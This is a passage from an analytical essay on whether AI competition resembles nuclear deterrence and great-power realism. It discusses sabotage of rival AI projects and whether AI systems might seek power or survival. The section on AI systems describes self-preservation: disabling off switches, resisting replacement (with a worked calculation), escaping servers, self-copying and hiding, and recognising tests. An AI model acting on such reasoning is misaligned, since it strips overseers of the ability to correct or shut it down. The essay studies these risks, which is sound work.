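How companies respond to the 14-day rule would help show whether they are waiting for one another. If OpenAI and Google adopt it and Anthropic then lengthens its own wait, the companies are cooperating once they trust each other to do the same, like the hunters in a stag hunt. If nobody adopts it and Anthropic quietly drops it, the pressure to race was probably too strong. If Congress rejected the waiting period that Amodei wants, that would help show why a company had slowed down. A company that was only preparing for regulation would no longer have a reason to continue, but one that feared a disaster would.

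## Testing the comparison with nuclear deterrence

The prediction that governments will deter one another over AI rests on a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Both cases involve governments, so the differences between companies and states matter less here. The comparison depends on whether a threat against a rival's AI project can deter as the threat of nuclear retaliation did.

People who compare AI with nuclear deterrence draw on several parts of nuclear history. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* mentions the Manhattan Project, the brief American monopoly on the bomb and the deterrence theory of the Cold War. Deterrence theory mostly concerns two powers that both have the weapon, but during the monopoly the Soviet Union was still trying to build one. Someone making a forecast about AI can easily describe a situation like the monopoly and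 then draw a conclusion from the later period of deterrence.

### How mutual assured destruction worked

Under mutual assured destruction, two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged that the ability to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack. Four conditions made such threats effective.

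Nuclear deterrence required enough weapons to survive a first strike. Submarines were the best protection, because an attacker couldn't find them all at once. A government that expected to lose its missiles on the ground would be tempted to fire them early. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement that gave priority to weapons likely to survive an attack. *The Manhattan Trap* calls the statement the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date.

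Deterrence also required each side to see an attack and know who had launched it. Satellites and radar could detect a missile in flight, and very few countries had such missiles.

The line that neither side could cross had to be clear. A nuclear explosion in an enemy's city is unmistakable. The line was less clear in Europe, where the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons against an invasion by conventional forces. Kissinger found this sort of threat hard to believe.

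Finally, the damage from retaliation had to outweigh anything an attacker could hope to gain. No conquest would have been worth the loss of Moscow or New York, so even a small chance of retaliation was a strong reason not to attack.

### A proposal to deter bids for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict a similar standoff over AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of dominant AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that no state will try because every state expects this. They think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

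The argument starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, which leads them to try to preserve their relative power. Suppose a state is about to build superintelligence. If it keeps control of the AI, it could dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the AI endangers everyone. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, even if they disagree about how hard superintelligence is to control.

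Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. A cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure would give its owner great power but leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact. A "strategic monopoly" would neutralise those weapons too. In her introduction to an interview with two Carnegie Endowment analysts, Luisa Rodriguez lists three ways some theorists think AI could do this: finding and destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks that command them, or improving missile defences.

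The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states keep the standoff stable by building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see some of what happens inside them, and telling one another in advance how they would escalate.

### Whether MAIM meets the nuclear conditions

The survival condition works differently for AI. The nuclear powers protected their weapons and left their cities exposed, but under MAIM the AI projects have to stay exposed, because a state that could shield its data centres could ignore the threat. The means of sabotage also have to survive. Missiles aimed at a data centre are as likely to survive as the rest of a country's arsenal, but a cyberattack relies on flaws that the target may find and repair, perhaps with the help of the AI it is building.

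A state might also spread a project across many sites. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that concentrating a project for secrecy makes it easier to destroy in one attack. It also acknowledges that if developers could train superintelligence at many scattered sites, or with far less computing power, rivals would find the work harder to monitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will make such training possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

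Visibility is a more mixed case. Today's largest projects need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph, and rivals can also watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. But photographs can't show what the chips are doing, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to open their data centres to some inspection. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why this is difficult. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it weakens the state that allows it. For example, showing rivals the layout of a data centre would also help them target it in an attack.

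The sabotage also has to be visible. If saboteurs quietly corrupt a training run, the engineers may blame their own code and start again. Covert sabotage can therefore delay a project without deterring anyone, unless the government behind it already believes that its rivals will attack.

A clear line is the hardest condition to meet. AI improves through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and no single release is as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a powerful, improvable model to the public. AI Frontiers goes further and calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy, because AI is a general-purpose technology. That objection is too broad to apply to MAIM, which concerns only bids for dominance, but AI's many uses would make such a bid hard to recognise.

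The line is also hard to time. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Drawing the line at that leap might leave rivals too little time to act, but drawing it much earlier would forbid work that looks like ordinary business.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this problem is unsolved. They list defining escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear boundaries or criteria for success. They reply that states can manage such problems by communicating clearly and adapting their verification methods. They count preparing cyberattacks on data centres among the "tame" problems, which technical work can solve.

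### How certain sabotage would have to be

Sabotage also harms the target much less than nuclear retaliation would. Suppose a government values a successful bid for dominance at 100 and would lose 25 if saboteurs wrecked its project. If sabotage works with probability s, a bid is worth 100(1 − s) − 25s, or 100 − 125s, on average, so the threat deters the government only if s is above 80 per cent.

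If the penalty is the loss of the country's cities, worth 10,000 on the same scale, the bid is worth 100 − 10,100s, so a probability of about 1 per cent is enough to deter it. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why mutual assured destruction could work despite a great deal of doubt about the penalty, while MAIM could work only with much less.

A government whose data centre burns down can also build another, so saboteurs would have to keep succeeding for as long as anyone kept trying. If saboteurs have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

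Critics doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two co-authors, says it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. It cites an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and a post by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how MAIM would need to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so the disagreement is partly technical.

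A missile strike would be more reliable than a cyberattack, but a threat to launch one would be harder to believe. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

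To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose many steps between doing nothing and bombing, with data centres far enough from cities that a strike would kill few people. This makes the threat of mild sabotage easier to believe, but mild sabotage is also the least likely to stop a determined state. Much of the case for MAIM therefore depends on whether any form of attack is both severe enough to work and limited enough for a government to order.

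### The record of stopping nuclear programmes

MAIM is supposed to deter states from building a weapon, whereas mutual assured destruction deterred them from using one they already had. The history of attempts to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons is therefore a better basis for predicting whether MAIM would work.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two episodes from that history. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to prevent its rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These episodes show that people contemplate such attacks, but the United States attacked neither country, and both developed nuclear weapons.

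*Foreign Affairs* published a longer criticism of the nuclear analogy in September 2026, which the news site Minval carried in Russian. It argues that people who want to copy the nuclear order for AI overestimate how well that order worked. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today only nine do. The article attributes this more to pressure from the superpowers, domestic politics and cost than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors, which usually get the credit.

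| How the programme ended, or didn't | Countries |
|---|---|
| The United States applied pressure, in some cases with offers of protection or trade | South Korea, Taiwan, Libya (with Britain) |
| Israel bombed the facilities | Iraq, Syria |
| The government decided for reasons of cost or domestic politics | Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa |
| The country built the bomb despite opposition | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |

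The two bombing cases are the closest to MAIM, but neither gives much reason to think it would work. Israel attacked countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China could. The threat of attack also hadn't deterred Iraq or Syria from building the reactors that Israel bombed. Iraq responded to the 1981 strike with a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

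South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes without a military strike, but they depended on the United States for their defence, and China doesn't. The record is therefore better evidence that a superpower could stop a dependent ally's AI project than that two superpowers will stop each other's.

The *Foreign Affairs* article also questions how well deterrence itself worked. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. American planners were preparing to invade Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there.

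Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 81 years would still have been 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 per cent. At that risk, the chance of getting through 300 years is about 5 per cent. Rendall and his co-authors argue that the lack of nuclear war so far has led governments to behave as if deterrence would never fail. A forecaster who gives MAIM a high probability of success because mutual assured destruction "worked" is relying on an outcome that luck may partly explain.

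The article also objects that AI is harder to track than nuclear material, partly because, according to Digi24's summary, people can copy and adapt a model. That difficulty matters more for treaties than for deterrence. The article's point that private companies build most advanced AI does affect MAIM, because a Chinese threat to the American government can restrain OpenAI or Google only if that government believes the threat and then restrains the company. A company might also cross the line without its government intending a bid for dominance.

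### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman share much the same expectation as MAIM, that a state would attack a rival's project, but treat it as a reason not to start a race. They accept, without defending them, two assumptions that supporters of an American race rely on. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this, behave rationally and put their own survival first. They aim to show that anyone who holds both assumptions should oppose a race.

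If superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, then China has good reason to attack an American project before it is finished. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike and hope that the United States, which also fears nuclear war, would limit its response. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

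They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States wouldn't be facing the rival that was supposed to justify the race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the two would be so close that neither could spare time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because if China can't keep up by stealing the research, it has more reason to attack.

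The other two dangers would arise even without a war. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways to control the AI system. A race to protect liberal democracy might also end it, because whoever controlled a system that could overpower foreign armies could probably overpower domestic institutions too.

A shared interest in survival doesn't guarantee restraint. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. If verification brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent, the United States would hold back.

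Katzke and Futerman therefore model the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9 (about 11 per cent), so even poor verification would be enough to justify holding back.

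That low figure comes entirely from their view that winning alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would be valuable because the United States could use part of it to make the technology safe. If he is right, racing alone might be worth more than 10, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and his co-authors reply that he assumes the United States could gain such a lead without China going to war, and would then choose to use it for safety. They see little sign that it would make that choice.

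### Three dangers of an AI race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. The three risks it describes are that the United States might lose the race, that the race might cause a war, and that humans might lose control of the winner's AI.

The argument about war comes from the study of power shifts. Since Thucydides, writers on international relations have seen one state's rapid rise as a cause of war, because a rival may prefer to fight before it falls too far behind. AI could worsen this fear of falling behind, since progress might be very fast and nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they would win. A secret cyberattack could add to the error if one side entered a crisis unaware that its systems were already compromised.

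This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being decisive. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence, and other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead. Rendall and his co-authors answer that mistaken fear could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis. The missile gap was also a false belief about a rival.

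The evidence for the danger of losing control of AI comes from machine learning rather than the history of states. For example, some AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training. A critic who rejects every argument drawn from Thucydides would still have to answer this evidence.

| Argument | Taken from history | Argued from the nature of AI | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM, in the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues | Governments consider attacking programmes that threaten their survival | AI projects are easy to sabotage, and superintelligence would speed up all military research | Governments will see a bid for dominance in time |
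| *The Manhattan Trap* | Arms races can cause conflict, and the ability to retaliate keeps the nuclear peace | Very rapid progress makes AI harder to control and concentrates power at home | Superintelligence is militarily decisive, and governments know it |
| *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* | Fear of a rising rival has led states to war | AI capabilities are hard to measure, and systems may pursue goals nobody intended | Some leaders will believe that a lead could be decisive |

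### Limits on use and limits on development

Ford (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement restricts what each government does with AI, but it didn't require either to slow its research or admit inspectors, so it is not evidence that they could agree on a threshold for MAIM.

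Safety research may be another area for agreement. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and his co-authors propose sharing methods of controlling AI for the same reason. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If they are right, a domestic law might be the first sign of restraint between the two countries.

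There is little sign yet that MAIM "already describes" relations between the United States and China. The American government has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It probably wouldn't let American companies supply the chips for Chinese data centres if it feared a Chinese bid for dominance enough to threaten those data centres. Rendall and his co-authors also find no clear evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, so the United States may not yet have a Chinese bid to deter.

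The prediction would be easier to test if either government told the other which projects would provoke sabotage. If a state then came close to starting such a project but stopped, and its officials said they feared sabotage, MAIM would have passed a test. If neither state ever makes a bid for AI dominance, forecasters will have to find out whether the threat deterred them or they never wanted to try.

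## Testing whether AI systems are placed like states without a common ruler

If structural realists are right that states seek power because of their position, an AI system in the same position might do so too, even if it is otherwise unlike a state. We therefore need to know what that position is and whether any AI system is in it.

### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

John Mearsheimer's version of structural realism, called offensive realism, predicts the fiercest competition. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, summarises the five assumptions that Mearsheimer made about great powers in 2001:

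1. Anarchy: there is no "government over governments".
2. Capacity to harm: every great power has some means of attacking the others.
3. Uncertainty: no state can be sure what the others intend to do with those means.
4. Survival: each state's main goal is to keep its territory and its control over its own political order.
5. Rationality: states think strategically, consider how others will respond, and look to the long term as well as the short.

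Mearsheimer derives aggression from these five assumptions together, none of which is that states are aggressive. A state has neighbours that could attack it, it can't be sure that they won't, and nobody will come to its rescue. If it loses its independence, it can't count on achieving any of its other aims. A government that thinks this through will want to be stronger than any possible attacker. Its neighbours will reason the same way, so even states that only want to be left alone end up competing.

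The safest position is hegemony, or dominance over every other state in the system. Armies have trouble fighting across oceans, so Mearsheimer expects great powers to settle for dominating their own region and to try to stop any other state from dominating another. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, a summary in India's World of an article he published in 2026, quotes his view that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

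Kenneth Waltz, who founded structural realism, reached a milder conclusion from much the same assumptions. A state that tries to dominate the others provokes them to arm and form alliances against it, so a prudent state wants only enough power to be safe. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will behave like states therefore has to say which theory they mean. A system that behaved as Waltz describes might guard its access to computing power, while one that behaved as Mearsheimer describes would try to ensure that nobody could ever threaten it.

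In both theories, a state's values and type of government have little effect on how it behaves. This makes the theories attractive to people who forecast AI, because nobody can yet reliably read an AI system's goals by looking inside it. If a system's situation determined its behaviour, forecasters wouldn't need to know its goals.

### Hendrycks's argument that AI systems could meet them

In his textbook, Hendrycks argues that AI systems could satisfy each of the same assumptions. He gives two reasons to expect self-preservation. The first is that a system has to keep running to achieve almost anything. A robot told to make coffee can't make it while switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though nobody gave it the aim of surviving. The second is selection, since systems that preserve themselves will become more common over time as the others disappear.

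He then describes four cases in which a system might have no higher authority to protect it. It might run outside the control of any company or government. It might work for criminals and so be unable to go to the police. Its owner might collapse, or a war or pandemic might weaken the institutions around it. Or it might advise political leaders or help to run an army, in which case he expects it to seek power for the same reasons states do.

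He covers the other assumptions more briefly. Hackers could destroy an AI system, so it can come to harm. Designers often give AI agents long-term goals and try to make them rational. Agents may be unable to tell what other agents intend, which would prevent them from making believable promises of peace.

Hendrycks claims only that AI systems would be in a position like that of states when all five conditions hold, and he adds that they may not always hold. To judge how likely this is, a forecaster still has to find out how often the conditions occur together.

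One of these assumptions also changes slightly when applied to AI systems. Mearsheimer assumes that great powers can harm one another, whereas Hendrycks points out that AI systems can be harmed. A system that only its own operators could damage would be vulnerable, but it would have no AI rival. To compete, AI systems must be able to damage one another, for example by hacking. Some can already attack other computers, so this condition is one of the easier ones to meet.

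Uncertainty about intentions may matter less among AI systems than among states. Engineers can copy a model and watch how it behaves in a thousand simulated crises, which the American government could not do with the Soviet leadership. However, a sophisticated model might recognise the test and behave differently. Hendrycks hopes that transparency research will let AI systems verify one another's intentions, and that better methods of control will let them commit not to attack. If so, people could remove uncertainty, one of the five conditions, which they have never managed to do for states.

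### The operators above the systems

Anarchy, the absence of a common authority, is the condition that present AI systems most clearly fail to meet. A company's engineers can pause, retrain or delete a model on the company's servers, and a court can order the company to do so. Two models that belong to the same company are under a common authority, like two departments of the same ministry. An American model and a Chinese one have no common authority above them, but each has an owner, so anarchy mainly describes the relationship between the owners.

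However, an authority that can restrain an AI system may not protect it. A citizen has little need for a private army because the police will usually deal with an attacker. An AI system's operators can stop a rival system from attacking it, but they can also delete it whenever they like. In this respect the system is more like an absolute monarch's servant than like France or Germany in 1914. Structural realism makes no predictions about such servants. The history of royal courts would be a closer analogy, and it includes much obedience and concealment and some revolts.

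Of Hendrycks's four cases, the system that runs outside anyone's control fits the theory best. But if it escaped from its developer's servers, it first sought power while an operator still had authority over it. Anarchy could therefore explain what the system did after the escape, but not the escape itself. The comparison with states is more useful if someone stole the model or its owner deliberately released it, because the system would then be in anarchy without having tried to get there.

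The other cases are less convincing. A criminal gang's AI system can't call the police, but the gang still has authority over it. A company in trouble is more likely to sell its models or shut them down than to leave them to defend themselves, though a war might leave nobody in charge. An AI system that helps run an army could recommend that the country acquire more power without seeking any for itself. In that case, the state is the one without a common ruler, and the system is one of its instruments.

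### What survival means for software

We can usually tell when a state has failed to survive, but it is much less clear what would count as the end of an AI system. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795, after its neighbours divided the last of its territory. The operators of an AI system can pause it for a month and restart it exactly where it stopped, or delete one copy while thousands of others continue to run. They can also retrain it so that it keeps its name and most of its abilities but pursues different goals.

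*Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, defines a system as valuing self-preservation if its internal states lead it to act in ways that require its current functional architecture to continue. The system doesn't have to fear death. Under this definition, retraining might threaten a system even when deleting a spare copy would not.

In the coffee example too, the robot has a reason to protect its goal rather than its body. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a replacement has an 85 per cent chance of finishing it if the operators switch the system off. Suppose also that resisting carries a 10 per cent chance that the operators find out and cancel the task. Resisting then gives a 0.9 × 90, or 81 per cent, chance that the task is finished, which is worse than letting the replacement take over. But if the replacement would pursue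 an entirely different goal, resisting raises the chance of achieving the system's goal from zero to 81 per cent.

Hendrycks describes a case in which an AI system's best option is to shut itself down. While guarding a database on its own server, it detects an intruder. It shuts down the server, and itself with it, to lock the intruder out, relying on its operators to understand and restore it later. A state in Mearsheimer's theory could hardly do the same, because it couldn't rely on anyone to restore its independence.

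States also have no designer who chooses how much they value their independence, whereas AI systems get their goals largely from training and instructions. *Against Coercion* notes that developers tell their models to regard themselves as tools and don't make continued existence one of the models' objectives, but it predicts that self-preservation will arise as a means to other goals. Several research groups have seen self-protective behaviour in controlled tests, but *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cautions that this doesn't show that the systems want to survive.

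Selection could produce the behaviour even if no designer intended it. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) describes a similar argument by Waltz that states that neglected their security would tend to disappear, whatever their leaders were trying to achieve. Waltz borrowed the idea from economists who thought that firms needn't aim for the highest profit, because the market would remove those that earned too little.

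Rendall objects that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive, so survival can't require any particular policy. Becoming and remaining a great power is much harder. Competition for great-power status favours states that expand their influence, even at some risk to their security. Their motives for expanding may be religious or ideological rather than a desire for influence.

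For AI systems, the result depends on who selects them. Developers and customers now decide which models run in large numbers. They would probably retrain or withdraw a model known to resist its operators, so selection favours models that are useful and at least appear obedient, which makes dog breeding a closer comparison than great-power politics. If AI systems began to copy themselves without permission, selection would favour those best at spreading and hiding, and Hendrycks's argument would become much stronger.

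### What corresponds to the state

Before asking whether an AI system would protect itself as a state does, we have to decide what "itself" refers to. There are at least four candidates, and the choice affects what we should expect.

| Candidate | What its survival would mean | Difficulty for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | The file continues to exist unaltered | It does nothing until someone runs it |
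| A running copy | Nobody stops the process | It may last only minutes, and an identical copy can finish its work |
| A group of agents | The group keeps its members and its way of making decisions | Its members may not act as one |
| A developer's whole fleet | The developer keeps all its systems in operation | Managers and engineers make many of the decisions |

The fleet is the largest and most powerful candidate for comparison with a state, but a prediction about the fleet is mostly a prediction about its developer. A group of agents is more like a state, because the members of both have to reach decisions together.

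The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied how a group can be an agent in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has beliefs about the world and goals for it, and acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. A group can meet this standard, but voting on each question separately may not be enough.

Suppose three ministers agree that their country should arm if and only if its neighbour is hostile and new weapons would deter it. The first minister thinks both are true, the second thinks only that the neighbour is hostile, and the third thinks only that weapons would deter it. The cabinet decides by two votes to one that the neighbour is hostile, and by the same margin that weapons would deter it. These decisions imply that the country should arm, but only the first minister thinks it should, so the cabinet contradicts itself by voting two to one against arming.

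A group needs a procedure that keeps its decisions consistent, and a state has a constitution, a chain of command and a civil service for this purpose. A thousand AI agents would also need such a procedure before we could treat them as a single party that guards its own survival. Copies of one model might decide consistently more easily than people do, since they start with the same training, but they could still make conflicting decisions if they had different information or instructions.

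The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2004 that states really are persons in the sense of having intentions, though many of his colleagues treat this as only a convenient way of talking. Slenzok doubts that states are united enough for structural realism to work. He compares the problem to one in biology, where scientists took years after Darwin to work out that natural selection acts mainly on genes. The prediction that selection will favour self-preserving AI has the same problem, because selection could favour quite different behaviour depending on whether it acts on models, copies or groups.

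In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman compares states, corporations and AI systems as artificial agents. He argues that people began building powerful artificial decision-makers several centuries ago, when they created states and corporations. These can do far more than any individual, need never die, and may act in ways that none of their members would choose. He takes the idea partly from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man and compared it with a machine. AI systems could depend much less than states and corporations do on people to carry out their decisions.

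Runciman's comparison gives us a reason to take artificial agents seriously, but it doesn't show that they lack a common ruler, as states do. Corporations are artificial agents too, and most of them obey a government and compete for customers. But the English East India Company, operating thousands of miles from the government that had chartered it, raised its own army and conquered much of India. It was the same kind of agent as other corporations, so its distance from any authority able to restrain it plausibly explains part of the difference. Greed and opportunity also played a large part, but this one case suggests that an artificial agent's situation can matter a great deal, and that operators who keep control of their AI systems remove one of the main causes of the behaviour they fear.

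### Whether the theory is true of states

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether Mearsheimer's theory is true even of states. Slenzok mainly objects that Mearsheimer's assumptions don't lead to his conclusion. Even if a hegemon is the safest state, it doesn't follow that trying to become one is safe. Of the five attempts Mearsheimer discusses, those by Napoleon, Wilhelm II, Hitler and imperial Japan all failed, usually ruining the state that tried. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were unusually weak.

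Slenzok also thinks Mearsheimer makes too much of uncertainty. Canadians can't be certain that the United States won't invade, but they have good reason to think it won't do so soon. Mearsheimer assumes that states are rational, which requires them to plan around other states' preferences, and they couldn't do that if intentions were completely unknowable. If governments can learn something about each other's intentions, peaceful governments can signal that they are peaceful. Mearsheimer needs an assumption beyond his five to get from "we can't be sure" to "we must assume the worst".

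Slenzok traces that assumption to survival. States would have to value security so highly that nothing else could make up for losing a little of it. Real governments also want schools, roads and re-election, and each extra tank adds less to their security than the one before. Turkey, a regional power, is far more secure than a small state that depends on its allies, so its leaders may reasonably decide they have enough security. Similarly, an AI system with a 99 per cent chance of completing its task can gain at most one percentage point from more protection, and it might lose much more by alarming its operators.

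Mearsheimer and his co-author Sebastian Rosato reply that states differ from firms on survival. A firm may willingly merge with another because it exists to make money for its owners, but political communities "exist in order to exist", so a state can't treat absorption by its neighbour as a good deal. Slenzok thinks this relies on an idealistic picture of nationalism. Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right about states, their reply weakens the comparison with AI. Developers build AI systems to do something for somebody, so on this point the systems are more like firms.

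Clarkson (2025), in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, argues that anarchy isn't enough to produce competition, even among parties that want to survive and can hurt one another. He relies on Rousseau, who imagined the first human beings as solitary wanderers without language. They had no government, but they seldom met and gave no thought to the future, so they had no reason to fight for power. Competition began only after some natural disaster pushed them together, and they came to deal with one another regularly and worry about what others might do later.

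Many AI systems today are closer to Rousseau's wanderers than to states. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations has no later rival to prepare for, even if nobody supervises it. An agent that works for months, remembers past dealings and expects to meet the same agents again is more like a state. By Clarkson's argument, forecasters should therefore watch how long systems run and how much they deal with one another, as well as who controls them.

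Realists defend their view best against the claim that better states would not need to compete. Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, accepted that democracies rarely fight one another but denied that the spread of democracy would end power politics. He argued that even if every state became a democracy, there would still be no authority above them, and a friendly state could later become an enemy. He wrote that "the internal excellence of states is a brittle basis of peace". He also granted that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumes have changed.

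Both parts of Waltz's defence matter for AI. If many AI systems were beyond anyone's control, good values might not keep them from competing, because each would still have to guard against the others. But as long as operators can restrain the systems, realists have no more reason to apply the theory to them than to the citizens of a well-policed town.

The historical record supports a weaker claim than Mearsheimer's. *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), a post on a history blog, calls realism a valuable tool for prediction because states very often behave as it suggests. The post adds that they don't always, and that norms and expectations matter a great deal. Drawing on the history of states, a forecaster could reasonably expect AI systems to tend to seek security, but has little basis for expecting them to be driven to dominate.

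### The separate claim that power is useful for most goals

People often support the prediction about AI systems with an argument that doesn't involve states. It starts from the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists self-protection, acquiring resources, self-improvement and keeping one's present goals as examples. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

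*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites mathematical work by Alexander Turner and colleagues for the claim that seeking power tends to be the best policy across a wide range of goals. For example, suppose a system must choose between a door that leads to one outcome and a door that leads to a choice among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it prefers, the second door is better three times out of four. The system therefore has a reason to keep its options open even if it has no rival and fears none.

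But the example's figure of three in four depends on picking the goal at random, and developers don't do that. If they train a system to prefer the outcome behind the left door, the number of outcomes behind the right one makes no difference. Hendrycks adds that power can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. Someone who hates traffic could become president and have a motorcade clear the roads, but it would be easier to avoid rush hour. Likewise, a robot sent to buy milk would waste time if it got rich first.

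In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow tested the general claim by asking what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He didn't find a similar tendency towards the other means people usually list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the fear that a superintelligent machine would cause a catastrophe.

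Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it will often help us predict what a system will do. We can't always say which of two options gives a system more power unless we know its goals. A large sum of money and access to a biology laboratory, for example, are useful for different things. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of a system with a good chance of gaining almost total power, since such power would help with nearly any goal.

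Gallow and Tarsney therefore disagree more about how much the logic matters than about the logic itself. Tarsney's argument gives a reason to worry about any system that could easily take control of nearly everything, whether or not that system has rivals. For weaker systems, both philosophers' work suggests that forecasters need to know a good deal about the systems' particular goals.

### When the comparison with states adds something

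Instrumental convergence can explain why a system might protect itself or gather resources. The comparison with states adds something only if the system's situation makes it seek more power than its goals alone would. A coffee-making robot that disables its off switch because it can't make coffee while switched off is acting on its goal. If it stockpiles weapons because another robot might attack it and nobody would help, it is behaving like a state in Mearsheimer's theory.

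Hendrycks uses instrumental convergence to argue that AI systems might seek to survive, as the comparison with states requires. If Gallow is right that rational agents have only a few convergent instrumental tendencies, the comparison loses some of its support, though selection or deliberate design could still produce systems that preserve themselves.

The two explanations also imply different precautions. If the goals are the cause, developers should train systems to have better ones. If the situation is the cause, better goals may not help much. Craig (2025) draws the same conclusion about people under structural realism, since an individual's moral concerns can make no difference if the system of states determines the outcome. The remedy in that case would be to change the situation by keeping an authority above AI systems, improving defences against hacking, or giving systems a reliable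 way to check one another's intentions.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by giving copies of one model the same task in two settings where a rival agent can try to delete the model's work. In one setting, nobody will intervene. In the other, an administrator reliably blocks the rival and restores anything it deletes, and the model has seen this happen. If the model gathers extra access and resources only when it has no protector, its situation is affecting its behavior, as structural realists would expect. If it gathers just as much in both settings, its goals or training are the better explanation, and the history of states does not improve the forecast.

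## Applying the theory of why states go to war to AI systems and humans

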